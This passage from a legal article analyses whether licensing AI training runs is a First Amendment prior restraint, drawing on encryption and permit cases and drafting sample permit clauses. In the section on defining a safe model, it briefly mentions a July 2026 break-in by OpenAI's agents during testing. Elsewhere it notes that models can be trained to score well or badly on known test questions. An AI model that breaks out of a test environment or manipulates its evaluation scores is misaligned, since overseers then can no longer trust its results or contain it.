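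The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision in 2000. Chief Judge Martin wrote that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared it with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Under his opinion, a court considers what the code does later, when it decides whether the government has justified the restriction. The court chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for that step. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must restrict no more speech than necessary to serve it.

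In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid. The government had just amended the rules, so the court told the trial court to decide first whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. *Junger* therefore does not establish that an agency licensing source code must follow *Freedman*.

The government won *Karn v. Department of State* before a trial judge in Washington in 1996. The State Department had let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed book on cryptography but classified a disk containing source code from the book as a munition. The judge assumed that the code was protected speech, found the export rule content-neutral and upheld it. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over licensing.

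### Gun files and a trading program

The company Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Its first dispute was with the State Department, which had applied the same arms-export rules to the files that it applied to Snuffle, and it ended in a settlement. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company in 2018 to stop publishing the files, and that the legislature made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer.

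The company and a gun-rights group sued and lost in February 2026 before the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment covers some code but not code that is purely functional. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She instead compared code to navigation charts, which contain information but have been treated by courts as tools, much like a compass.

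Krause directed courts to ask, in each case, what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company's complaint listed many file types without explaining what most of them did. The company had declined the trial court's offer to let it add the missing facts, so the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal without reaching the prior restraint claim.

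Krause drew on two cases from the Second Circuit in New York for the question of who is communicating with whom. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers advertised it as a system to follow mechanically, and the commission required them to register as trading advisers. The court held that software used this way is not protected speech, because it works without engaging the customer's mind or will. A year later, the same court held in a case about software for unlocking DVDs that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected, but code that programmers share with one another can be, even when it is object code.

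*Vartuli* is useful to a drafter because the government required people to register before selling software. The court allowed this for a program whose instructions customers followed without thinking. It distinguished publishing software to convey information or opinions, a distinction Defense Distributed's lawyers emphasize.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, those lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to take the gun-file case. They want courts to treat communicative code as speech from the start and consider its function only afterwards, as in *Junger*. They also report that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted Krause's approach within about two weeks. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices requested a response. The state filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport,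 Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The petition was still pending in early December.

If the Court adopts the petitioners' view, a developer would have an easier time early in its lawsuit. But even under Krause's approach, a developer could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by explaining in its complaint what its models write and who reads it.

### How a training permit differs

The encryption rules controlled sharing code. Bernstein could run Snuffle on his own computer without a license, but needed one to publish it online. A training permit controls running code and leaves engineers free to share it. This difference favors the government. Fletcher was most troubled by efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, which she distinguished from controls on encryption products. An engineer who starts a training run is also giving instructions to a computer, and the Second Circuit never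 protects such instructions.

A developer would answer that a court should focus on what the computation produces, as *Lakewood*'s majority focused on the newspapers rather than the metal box that held them. On that view, the difference between an export license and a training permit helps the developer, because Bernstein could still print his code in a journal without an export license, whereas refusing a training permit prevents the model from existing in any form.

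The second difference is in what people can read. If model weights are like object code, as Mark and Scher think, the *Bernstein* ruling doesn't cover them. This also favors the government, but only if the court considers only the weights. A language model produces text that anyone can read, unlike an encryption program, whose output is unreadable to outsiders. Gwin's argument from ordinary use, which defeated Junger, would help an AI developer because most people use a chatbot for the words it produces.

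That is less true of AI agents. If a person asks a model about currency futures and thinks over the answer, the answer has engaged her mind in the way *Vartuli* required, but when an agent places the trades itself, nobody reads anything before the trades happen. A permit required before training can't separate these uses, because the same weights can do both. The government's argument from function gets stronger as more of a model's work consists of acting on computers.

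The encryption rules also denied encryption software exceptions that applied to other software, such as those for publicly available programs and university research. A compute threshold without exemptions does not single out one kind of software in this way, which helps the government's case.

The licensing standards differ less. The evaluation permit's only test, "safe", gives an official about as little guidance as "national security and foreign policy interests" did under the encryption rules. Those rules gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make its first decision, while the evaluation permit sets no limit. If a court found the necessary nexus and followed the *Bernstein* panel, the evaluation permit would fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules.

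The government also never argued in *Bernstein* that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, the narrow ground on which courts might allow even a classic prior restraint. That argument would have been hard to make about an unfinished program. A government defending a training permit would probably make it, since the case for requiring permission rests on irreversible harms. A real danger of that kind would make judges more sympathetic than they were to the Commerce Department. But the danger would also have to be immediate, and a developer might not release the model for months after training it.

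## Choosing which safeguards a permit scheme must have

Even if a training permit meets the nexus test, the agency may not need every safeguard that *Freedman* required of film censors. Some officials license speakers without judging anything they say. A fire inspector approves a bookstore's exits, and a parks department checks that two rallies haven't booked the same lawn. The U.S. Supreme Court applies lighter rules to permit systems like these. For a drafter, the biggest practical difference is whether an agency that wants to refuse a permit must go to court and prove its case, or may refuse and wait for the applicant to sue.

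### The Dallas licenses

In 1986 Dallas began to require licenses for "sexually oriented businesses" to reduce crime and urban blight. The category included adult bookstores and theaters but also escort agencies. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application, but he could not issue a license until the health department, the fire department and the building official had approved the premises. They had no deadline, although the city said at oral argument that it gave applicants the inspectors' telephone numbers.

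In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Dallas could not enforce this licensing requirement against businesses engaged in protected expression. But the justices split three ways over which *Freedman* safeguards the scheme needed, and no opinion on that question had a majority.

Justice O'Connor, joined by Justices Stevens and Kennedy, kept the safeguards against delay. The city had to decide within a specified and reasonable time, and a rejected applicant had to have the possibility of prompt court review. She did not require the city to go to court or bear the burden of proof there, mainly because Dallas officials reviewed each applicant's general qualifications, which she called a "ministerial action", and did not judge the content of any book or film. She also expected applicants to challenge a denial in court, because a bookstore owner has no business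 without a license, whereas a film exhibitor might drop one film to avoid a lawsuit.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, would have kept all the *Freedman* safeguards. Two years earlier, the Court had held that North Carolina must either license professional charity fundraisers promptly or go to court. Brennan saw no relevant difference between the cases, because officials in the fundraiser case didn't have to judge content either and the fundraisers' livelihoods were also at stake. He thought the harm came from silencing a speaker, whatever reason the official gave. This is a good argument, and O'Connor's reply was weak, saying only that the fundraiser case had not addressed the proper scope of the safeguards.

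Justice White and Chief Justice Rehnquist would have required none of the *Freedman* safeguards, because the Dallas ordinance did not regulate content and the appeals court had found its standards objective enough. White noted that the city had granted 147 of 165 license requests while the case was on appeal. He also asked why a supermarket that sells magazines shouldn't get special procedures if bookstores do. Justice Scalia would have upheld the ordinance because he thought a city could ban businesses that specialize in highly explicit material, and could therefore license them on any terms.

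Six justices required at least a deadline and prompt court review, and a different group of six refused to make the city start the lawsuit. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest one that supports the result, which here is O'Connor's.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two other states, did this in a case about licenses for erotic dancers. Judge Newsom (2025), in *Wacko's Too, Inc. v. City of Jacksonville*, read the cases as setting a stricter standard for censors with a lot of discretion and a looser one for relatively objective licensing. Under Jacksonville's ordinance, a dancer could keep working while the sheriff considered her application, but if he refused it she had to stop until a court ruled in her favor. The clubs argued that she should be able to keep working until the court ruled. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because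 it thought that protection belonged with the duty to sue, and the city had no such duty. It cited Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings that also hadn't required local governments to sue before refusing adult-business licenses.

Courts have sometimes struggled to apply O'Connor's opinion. In *Graff v. City of Chicago* (1993), a Seventh Circuit panel relied on it to strike down a permit law for newsstands because the law gave courts too little oversight. The full court then ruled for the city, over a dissent that called the result inconsistent with both *Lakewood* and the Dallas case.

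O'Connor's reasoning fits the checklist permit well, because an official who compares a developer's documents with a list of security controls is reviewing the developer's qualifications, much as the Dallas fire department did. The reasoning doesn't fit the evaluation permit, where the official studies text that earlier models produced.

Her point about incentives is less certain for AI. A company that has paid for a cluster of thousands of chips can afford to sue and has plenty of reason to. But it will need another permit from the same agency next year, so it may prefer to change its plans quietly instead of suing, like the exhibitor who drops one film.

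### The Chicago park permits

The Chicago Park District required a permit for amplified sound and for any park event of more than 50 people. It could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, such as an incomplete application, unpaid damage from an earlier event or a conflicting booking, and it had to give its reasons in writing. A group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana received some permits but not others, and argued that the district, like Maryland's film board, should have to go to court whenever it refused one.

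In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected that argument. Justice Scalia wrote that *Freedman* did not apply, because the permit system was a content-neutral regulation of the time, place and manner of using a public park. None of the 13 grounds concerned what a speaker might say. The rule covered picnickers and soccer players as well as protesters, and it was meant to share limited space, protect the park and keep people safe.

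The Court still required adequate standards to guide the official's decision and effective court review of it. The Park District met these requirements because its grounds for refusal were reasonably specific and objective, and it had to decide by a deadline and explain any refusal.

Mark and Scher rely on *Thomas* when they write, in the first version of their paper, that procedural safeguards are "unnecessary" for a content-neutral scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. They are right about the government's duty to go to court. But their statement follows a list of four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. *Thomas* expressly requires clear standards, and it also requires effective court review. A drafter who took the statement literally could leave both out of a content-neutral law and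 lose when the law is challenged.

Leaving out a deadline would also be risky. The Court mentioned the Park District's deadline among its reasons for upholding the ordinance, and O'Connor had treated unlimited time to decide as a form of unbridled discretion. A general law without standards can fail in court. The RCFP, a press-freedom group, reported that an appeals court ruled against Chicago's license for street peddlers in a suit by a man who wanted to sell his book. The ordinance had no reasonable criteria for granting or denying a license.

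*Thomas* also may not cover AI training at all. Developers train models in private data centers, and one training run doesn't stop another, whereas a park belongs to the government and can hold only so many people. When the Court said it had never applied *Freedman* to content-neutral permits, it was referring to permits for speech in a public forum, meaning a place such as a park that the government opens to speakers. In a footnote, the Court also distinguished the Dallas ordinance as one that targeted businesses selling sexually explicit speech.

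A training permit seems to fall between these two cases. Its conditions may be as neutral as the Park District's, but it licenses private businesses, and if nearly all of them build language models, a court could easily compare them to the Dallas bookstores. The government would reply that the Park District won mainly because its officials didn't judge content, which could also be true of an AI agency. It's hard to say which comparison a court would prefer. A drafter can avoid the question by including a firm deadline and prompt court review, which would meet the requirements of both cases.

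### When ordinary court procedure is enough

Before 2004, appeals courts disagreed about what "prompt judicial review" meant under the Dallas decision. The Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits required a prompt ruling. Others, including the Fifth and Eleventh, required only that the applicant could get into court quickly, however long the judge then took to rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of Littleton v. ZJ Gifts* (2004) that license applicants are entitled to a prompt court ruling, not just prompt access to a court. But it found Colorado's ordinary court procedure good enough, so the city did not need the special timetable that *Freedman* had suggested for film censorship. The adult bookstore in the case had opened close to a church and a day care center, where the zoning rules forbade it. Instead of applying for a license, it brought a facial challenge to the licensing ordinance,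 and it stayed open throughout the litigation.

Justice Breyer, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, relied partly on judges' power to speed up urgent cases and their willingness to use it. He also relied on the ordinance, which listed eight circumstances in which the city had to refuse a license, including false information, unpaid taxes and certain recent criminal convictions. Officials could easily apply such criteria, and judges could quickly review the resulting decisions. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but warned that the mere possibility of a quick ruling would not protect speakers from a real censor.

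The checklist permit could qualify for the same treatment, because it is about as easy to determine whether a developer filed a document describing a required control as whether a bookseller paid his taxes. The evaluation permit could not qualify, because "safe" is far from an objective criterion and a judge would need expert evidence just to understand the dispute.

One of Breyer's reasons is weaker for AI. He expected that some applicants would always get licenses, so a customer who couldn't buy a magazine at one store could find it at another. If an agency stops a developer from training a model, no other company can supply that model, although rival chatbots may answer many of the same questions. This difference probably wouldn't make a well-drafted checklist permit invalid on its face. But the Court let applicants challenge undue delay in individual cases, and a developer whose computing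 cluster sat idle would have a good argument for a faster ruling.

### Telling content-based from content-neutral rules

The safeguards a permit scheme must have therefore depend largely on whether it is content-based. Newsom set out the current test in the Jacksonville case, quoting a 2025 Supreme Court decision about TikTok. A law is content-based if its text applies to speech because of the topic, idea or message. A law with neutral wording also counts as content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to the speech's content, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, while content-neutral ones face intermediate scrutiny.

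The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that good motives don't make a content-based law neutral. The case involved a town with different rules for political signs, ideological signs and other kinds. An agency that refuses permits because of certain topics therefore can't make its rule neutral by saying it only wants to prevent harm. In 2022, however, in another case about signs, the Court rejected the view that a rule is always content-based if it considers the function or purpose of speech. An AI agency would cite that decision to argue that its concern is what people can do with a model's output, not the opinions expressed.

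Scrutiny determines whether the government may impose a rule at all, and safeguards are a separate requirement governing how officials decide each application. A government with an excellent reason for its rule can still lose in court if its procedures are inadequate. States may punish people for showing obscene films, for example, but Maryland still needed the *Freedman* safeguards for its board to screen films for obscenity before they were shown.

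Whether a law is content-based also doesn't settle which safeguards apply. Dallas regulated businesses based on the sexual content of what they sold, and O'Connor declined to decide whether this made the ordinance content-based. She excused the city from going to court because its officials didn't judge content in handling applications. For an AI permit, what the official reads before deciding may matter more than how the law defines a covered model.

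The "secondary effects" doctrine has helped cities defend rules for adult businesses, because courts treat those rules as content-neutral if the city's concern is something like neighborhood crime. Newsom applied the doctrine in the Jacksonville case because precedent required him to, but he wrote separately that the logic of *Reed* casts serious doubt on it. AI agencies shouldn't count on it. Courts have applied it mainly to adult entertainment, and if a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the danger comes from the explanation itself rather than from nearby crime.

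### Tests that read a model's answers

A permit scheme that requires tests for dangerous abilities is the hardest kind to classify as content-based or content-neutral. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call mandatory safety tests content-based because they examine text, so they advise lawmakers to prepare for either ruling. They also accept that instructions for a biological weapon are speech, so a rule against such instructions would have to survive strict scrutiny. To improve the rule's chances, they propose that the government define each risk precisely, starting from the safety frameworks that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

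Mark and Scher find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training for designated terrorist groups, even training in peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. This helps an agency concerned about future harm, but the analogy is imperfect. The law in *Holder* stopped people from helping particular groups, while refusing a permit to train a model would deprive all of its users, most of whom have no interest in weapons. *Holder* also concerned a criminal prohibition, not a license, so it doesn't excuse an agency from the *Freedman* safeguards.

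Licensing exams for tour guides are a closer comparison in some ways, and appeals courts have disagreed about them. The Fifth Circuit upheld New Orleans's requirement that guides know the city, treating it as content-neutral. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Licensing Requirements* notes a 2014 ruling that Washington's 100-question test on historical sites violated guides' free speech rights. A defender of AI testing would argue that an agency running a capability test, like New Orleans examining its guides, uses the answers only to measure ability. But a city tests guides to make sure they know enough, while an agency testing for weapons knowledge would refuse permission because of information the model has and might give people, which is closer to a film board's reason for refusing a film.

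A court might also classify two tests differently even if the same statute required both. It might call a test content-neutral if the agency checks whether a model can break into a practice computer, because the result depends on what happens to the computer. It might call a test content-based if the agency asks the model for instructions on growing a virus and grades the reply, because the agency is then judging the information in a text.

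### Matching designs to safeguards

The table below applies these rules to four conditions a legislature might attach to a training permit. "Basic safeguards" means clear standards, a deadline for the agency and a prompt court ruling under ordinary procedure. *Thomas* might not require all of these for a neutral permit, but they would satisfy the Dallas and Littleton decisions. "Full safeguards" adds the remaining *Freedman* requirements: the agency must go to court to block the training run, bear the burden of proof and get a faster ruling.

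| Condition for the permit | Argument that it is content-neutral | Argument that it is content-based | Safeguards if neutral | Safeguards if content-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone: the agency must issue the permit once the developer reports the size of the run | The count of operations is the same whatever the model learns or says | Lawmakers may have chosen the line because they disliked what large language models say | Basic | Basic at least. Officials judge no content, so they probably need not sue, but the law faces strict scrutiny |
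| Security and reporting conditions, as in the checklist permit | Locks, access controls and theft reports have nothing to do with a model's message | A reporting duty could cover offensive or false answers if the law defines "incident" loosely | Basic | Full, if officials may refuse a permit because of reported answers |
| Tests of named dangerous abilities through a model's answers | The agency looks for a function, such as breaking into computers, and ignores opinions | Officials read the answers and refuse permission because of the information in them | Basic, with pass marks fixed in advance so that a court can check them quickly | Full, and the law faces strict scrutiny |
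| General finding of safety, as in the evaluation permit | "Safe" names no topic or viewpoint, and the agency is concerned with conduct | Nothing stops an official from calling an unwelcome opinion unsafe | Basic, but the permit fails until the legislature defines "safe" | Full, plus a definition of "safe", and the law faces strict scrutiny |

A drafter can be fairly confident that security conditions don't need full safeguards, but should plan on them for a general finding of safety. Full safeguards are also prudent for capability tests, because no court has classified such a test. They would burden the agency, however, which would have to sue to stop a training run and could easily lose without strong evidence.

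Another reason to keep capability tests out of the security permit is that a developer can argue that a combined permit needs full safeguards for the whole decision. The agency may then have to go to court even when its only objection is a missing lock. With separate permits, officials could refuse the security permit under the basic safeguards and would have to sue only when they object to what a model can say.

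## Writing standards that limit official discretion

Written standards are the one safeguard that every permit scheme for speech must have. Even the Chicago parks' permit scheme needed them, though it did not have to follow *Freedman*. A standard here is a rule that sets out when an official should grant or refuse a permit, precisely enough for a judge to review the decision.

### What Lakewood's ordinance lacked

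Lakewood asked the courts to assume that its mayor would deny newsrack permits only to protect residents' health, safety or welfare. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to presume such good faith. If a city claims that its law limits an official, the limits must appear in the text, in a binding interpretation by a court or agency, or in well-established practice.

The majority thought that neither requiring the mayor to give reasons for a refusal nor letting the newspaper challenge it in court helped much, though Justice White pointed to both in dissent. A mayor could satisfy the ordinance by writing that a permit was "not in the public interest". He could also grant the permit but, without explaining why, make the newspaper put its box where few people would find it. Even quick court review can't replace standards, because a judge needs them to evaluate the refusal.

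Standards reduce both of the dangers that the majority saw in the mayor's power. A newspaper that knows exactly what it must do to get a permit has little reason to censor itself in the hope of pleasing the mayor. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) raises a similar concern and argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression.

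A written standard makes it harder for an official to refuse a permit for one reason and offer the court a better one later. The majority in Lakewood pictured a struggling newspaper with unpopular views, which might give in or close down because it couldn't afford to sue. Even if it sued and won, it couldn't go back and sell last year's papers.

### Wording that failed in Birmingham and Forsyth County

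On Good Friday 1963, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth helped lead 52 people on a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama. They walked four blocks, mostly on the sidewalk, before the police arrested them for marching without a permit. A city ordinance let the city commission refuse a permit whenever it thought the "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it.

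The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Shuttlesworth's conviction in 1969. It held that a law requiring a license for speech must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards", while Birmingham's commissioners had only their own ideas of welfare and decency to guide them. A long list of vague criteria is no better than a single one, and may be worse, because an official who can't refuse a march permit on grounds of safety can still refuse it on grounds of convenience.

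Alabama's highest court had tried to save the ordinance in 1967 by reading it as an ordinary traffic rule that required the city to grant a permit unless the march would unduly disturb other people's use of the streets. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "a remarkable job of plastic surgery", but it came four years after Shuttlesworth's march. In 1963, officials had plainly read the ordinance as giving them complete power. When Shuttlesworth's representative asked for a permit that year, Commissioner Connor answered, "I will picket you over to the City Jail."

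A court's narrow interpretation can save a vague permit law if officials follow that interpretation from the start. *Diminishing the First Amendment Rights of Newsracks*, a 1990 law journal comment, contrasts Birmingham's case with *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941). In *Cox*, the state's highest court had read a standard into a vague parade law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as interpreted. Nothing suggested that officials had applied it differently.

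An AI agency could therefore fix a vague statute by adopting a narrow and binding interpretation before it handles any applications. It can't ask developers to delay a challenge while it works one out. According to a footnote in *Lakewood*, someone challenging a permit law in federal court doesn't have to wait for a state court to interpret it or for officials to establish a practice.

Permit fees need standards too. In 1987, policing one civil rights march in Forsyth County, Georgia, cost more than $670,000, most of which the state paid. The county then let its administrator charge up to $1,000 for a permit, depending on the cost of handling the application and keeping order. In 1989 he charged $100 to the Nationalist Movement, a white supremacist group that wanted to rally against the Martin Luther King holiday. He had charged a bike race $25 and the Girl Scouts $5. He testified that he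 set the fee by his own judgment of what was reasonable.

In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the county's permit fee ordinance by five votes to four. The administrator could set the fee without using objective factors or explaining his decision. The county also planned to charge more when it expected a hostile crowd, so a group unpopular with "bottle throwers" would pay more because of its opinions. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in a work of the same name, say the majority objected that the administrator had too much discretion to base the fee on how controversial the speech was likely to be. The $1,000 cap didn't save the ordinance, because the majority objected to how the fee was set rather than to its size.

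Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that the majority had inferred unlimited discretion from four fees, and he would have sent the case back to find out whether the county had a policy. His objection to the evidence seems reasonable, but it should worry an AI agency more than reassure it. Only a few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, so the agency's first four decisions may be most of the practice a court can examine. If those decisions are inconsistent, the agency will struggle to show that it follows any rule.

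### The room that Chicago's park officials kept

Chicago could refuse a park permit on 13 grounds, including that an event would present "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of park users, staff or the public. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the list, so the word "safety" doesn't by itself invalidate a permit law, even though Birmingham's ordinance had used it too.

This is probably the best precedent for a government that wants to leave its AI agency some judgment. But the Court approved the list as a whole, and most of its items were far more precise, such as unpaid fees and double bookings. Park staff also have long experience judging whether a bonfire or a stage is dangerous, and a judge can understand their explanation without much help, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a model that will be more capable than any before it.

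Chicago's officials could also overlook small defects in an application. Under the ordinance, they "may" refuse a permit on the listed grounds, and the marijuana campaigners argued that this wording let officials excuse their favorites. The Court accepted the city's explanation that it would overlook only harmless defects. It said judges could deal with any pattern of favoritism, and that a rule against all waivers would stop harmless events for no good reason. An AI agency could likewise forgive a missing signature, but forgiving a missing security control would be much harder to defend, because the permit exists to ensure that such controls are in place.

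Two of Chicago's grounds for denying a permit referred to the park district's regulations, and the Court did not object. This suggests that a statute can leave details to published rules.

### Replacing "safe"

The evaluation permit allows training only if the agency "finds that the planned model will be safe". An official could in good faith take "safe" to mean that a model won't help hackers, or that it won't upset teenagers. A developer can't tell which meaning the agency will choose, and a judge would have no basis for calling either one wrong. Real proposals have similar wording. Smith suggested that developers should have to show that a model "would behave in a safe manner" before getting a license to release it.

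The drafter first has to decide which danger the permit is supposed to address. If it is that a model skilled at breaking into computers might be stolen, the clause could read:

> (1) The Agency must issue a training permit to an applicant that files a plan to run the Schedule 3 intrusion test after every 10²⁵ operations of training.
>
> (2) If the model completes 20 or more of the 100 tasks in the test, the permit holder must pause training until it has installed the security controls in Schedule 4.
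>
> (3) The Agency must not consider any other output of any model when it applies this section.

A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would involve 12 tests. This fits Smith's advice to test models at regular intervals during training, and the agency would not have to predict the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. The test would measure whether the model can break into practice computers, so officials would not be judging the ideas in its answers. A judge could settle most disputes by checking whether the model completed 19 tasks or 20, without deciding whether 20 is the right number.

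The Lawfare article by Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield supports naming abilities in this way, arguing that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions based on what software does, even for source code. The *Bernstein* panel's decision shows that the record is more mixed, but a standard that names an ability is still easier to defend than one that uses the word "safe".

A number is only objective if the schedule also says how to produce it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain task on each try. If it gets 20 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is

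1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The same model would therefore usually fail the task under one set of rules and usually complete it under another. An official who could choose the number of tries after the test began would have nearly as much discretion as Lakewood's mayor. The schedule should also fix the time limit and the tools the model may use.

Luck also affects the score. A model with a 22% chance of completing each of the 100 independent tasks should trigger the pause, but it will score below 20 about 28% of the time. If the developer may take the test three times and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the pause rises to about 62%. The schedule needs to specify which score counts or require an average of several tests.

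Paragraph (3) stops the agency from using this permit to respond if the model turns out to be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure. Lawmakers could add a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but that might require the full *Freedman* safeguards.

### Replacing "in the public interest"

The ban with exemptions lets the Secretary waive it if she "considers a waiver to be in the public interest". The *Lakewood* majority imagined a mayor using almost the same words to hide his real reasons. The phrase "if the Secretary considers" widens her discretion further, because a court would review whether she held that opinion, not whether it was right.

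"Public interest" usually stands for several practical concerns that the drafters didn't write down. Here is a waiver clause that states some of them:

> The Secretary must grant a waiver if
>
> (a) the planned training run will use no more than 10²⁷ operations;
>
> (b) the data center has passed a Schedule 1 security inspection within the past 12 months; and
>
> (c) no court or agency has found, in a final written decision within the past three years, that the applicant broke the terms of a training permit.

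Item (c) adapts one of Chicago's grounds, which let the park district refuse a group that had violated an earlier permit. It lets the Secretary consider an applicant's record, but only what someone has already proved, so she couldn't refuse a company because she distrusts its chief executive.

The Secretary also couldn't help a promising cancer project that needed 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. Legislators who dislike that result can raise the limit, or say what counts as a cancer project and who decides, but they can't just tell her to use common sense.

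The statute should define the operation count to include all the operations that went into a run's starting weights. Otherwise a developer could train a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and continue the next day in what it calls a new run. The legislature would also have to revise the threshold as training methods improve.

### Replacing "such other conditions as the agency considers necessary"

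Drafters often end a permit section with a catch-all clause like this because they can't anticipate everything. But it is nearly identical to the "necessary and reasonable" provision that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Lakewood*.

Permit conditions can be more dangerous to speech than refusals because they attract less attention. An agency might approve a training run on condition that the model decline questions about elections. The developer would be tempted to agree because thousands of its chips would be idle, and there would then be no refusal to challenge.

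Smith's list of possible license requirements is a good source of replacements. It includes secure facilities, limits on who can access a model, programs against insider threats, and protections for the weights built into the hardware. A clause based on that list might read:

> The Agency must attach each of the following conditions to every permit for a run above the size stated in that condition, and may attach no others:
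>
> (a) above 10²⁶ operations, two named employees must approve each copy of the model weights;
>
> (b) above 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an auditor from the Schedule 4 list must test the data center's access controls every 90 days; and
>
> (c) above 10²⁷ operations, the permit holder must store the weights only on hardware listed in Schedule 5.

The word "must" is there to protect unpopular developers, since it keeps the agency from imposing the expensive conditions only on companies it dislikes. A drafter should be careful about adding words like "adequate" or "appropriate" to such a list. Requiring an "adequate insider threat program" would give the agency back much of the discretion that the clause took away.

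The fee can also follow a fixed formula. At $10,000 for every 10²⁵ operations, the fee for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be $120,000, whatever the public thought of the developer. A fee that covered the agency's "costs of responding to public concern" would repeat Forsyth County's mistake of tying the fee to the public's reaction.

### The problem that nobody can define a safe model

An AI researcher might find these clauses naive because nobody can yet specify in advance what makes an advanced model safe. A fixed list will let through a model that passes every test but is dangerous in a way nobody thought of. Tests can also go wrong while running, as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. Once a model can reach the outside world, it may find help there, so its score may be unreliable.

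This objection is correct about the science, but it is a weak reason to use the word "safe" as a standard. A vague standard lets an official stop a dangerous model only if she can recognize the danger, and in that case she can usually describe it and add it to the next version of the rules. Otherwise she is guessing, and a court will ask why she ruled against this developer and not its competitor.

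A harder version of the objection is that experienced testers sometimes notice a model behaving strangely long before they can say what is wrong, so a rule that makes the agency wait for a definition may make it wait too long. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, which should be able to react "in a bold and flexible manner". The First Amendment limits that flexibility when officials decide individual applications, but leaves more of it when they write general rules for every developer. An AI agency should therefore be allowed to move quickly in writing those rules.

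**Published agency rules.** The statute would name the dangers, and the agency would write the tests and pass marks into regulations. Mark offers the Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of drugs as one model for AI licensing. Drug law also uses the word "safe", but decades of regulations and decisions have defined it. A new AI agency would have no such body of rules and decisions, and it would be licensing something much closer to speech than a drug is.

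Writing the standards into rules causes delay, since federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major rule. The permit requirement should not take effect until the rules are published, or developers could challenge it while "safe" still meant whatever an official wanted. Unpublished rules don't solve the problem, because a developer can hardly plan around a standard it can't read. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had not released its AI framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

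A test loses its value when most new models pass it or when its questions end up in their training data. The statute could make each test expire after 12 months unless the agency renews or replaces it. Agencies miss deadlines, so the statute also has to specify what happens to permits if a test expires before the agency acts. Stopping permits would let the agency halt all training by doing nothing, which a court is unlikely to accept. Continuing to issue permits without the test is constitutionally safer and gives the agency a strong reason to finish on time, although the country loses some protection until the agency catches up.

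An agency that updates its questions may also be tempted to keep them secret, because developers can train their models to do well or badly on any it publishes. It could publish the scoring rules and some sample questions, and let only a judge and the developer's lawyers see the rest under a court order. That would slow lawsuits and make it harder for the developer's own engineers to explain a bad result.

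A panel of experts applying written criteria could assess evidence that can't be reduced to a score. The statute would ask five experts a narrow question, such as whether the model gained control of a computer that the testers had told it not to access, rather than whether the model is safe. Each expert would cite the evidence for her answer, and the agency would have to follow the majority.

Good panelists would be hard to find. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and universities and that the federal government lacks it, so many of the best candidates will have worked for the applicant or one of its few competitors. Excluding them would weaken the panel, but if they served, a developer who was refused a license could easily allege a conflict of interest. The written question put to the panel matters more than the number of experts on it. A commission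 also decided Birmingham's parade permits, and having several members did not make up for the lack of a standard.

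## Setting deadlines, the burden of proof and court review

A clear written standard helps a developer little if the agency never applies it, or if the developer has to win a lawsuit before it can start training. Both can happen under the evaluation permit, so a drafter who wants to give it the full *Freedman* safeguards has to set deadlines in days and specify what the government must prove. The checklist permit needs only a deadline for the agency and a prompt ruling under ordinary court procedure.

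### How many days courts have allowed

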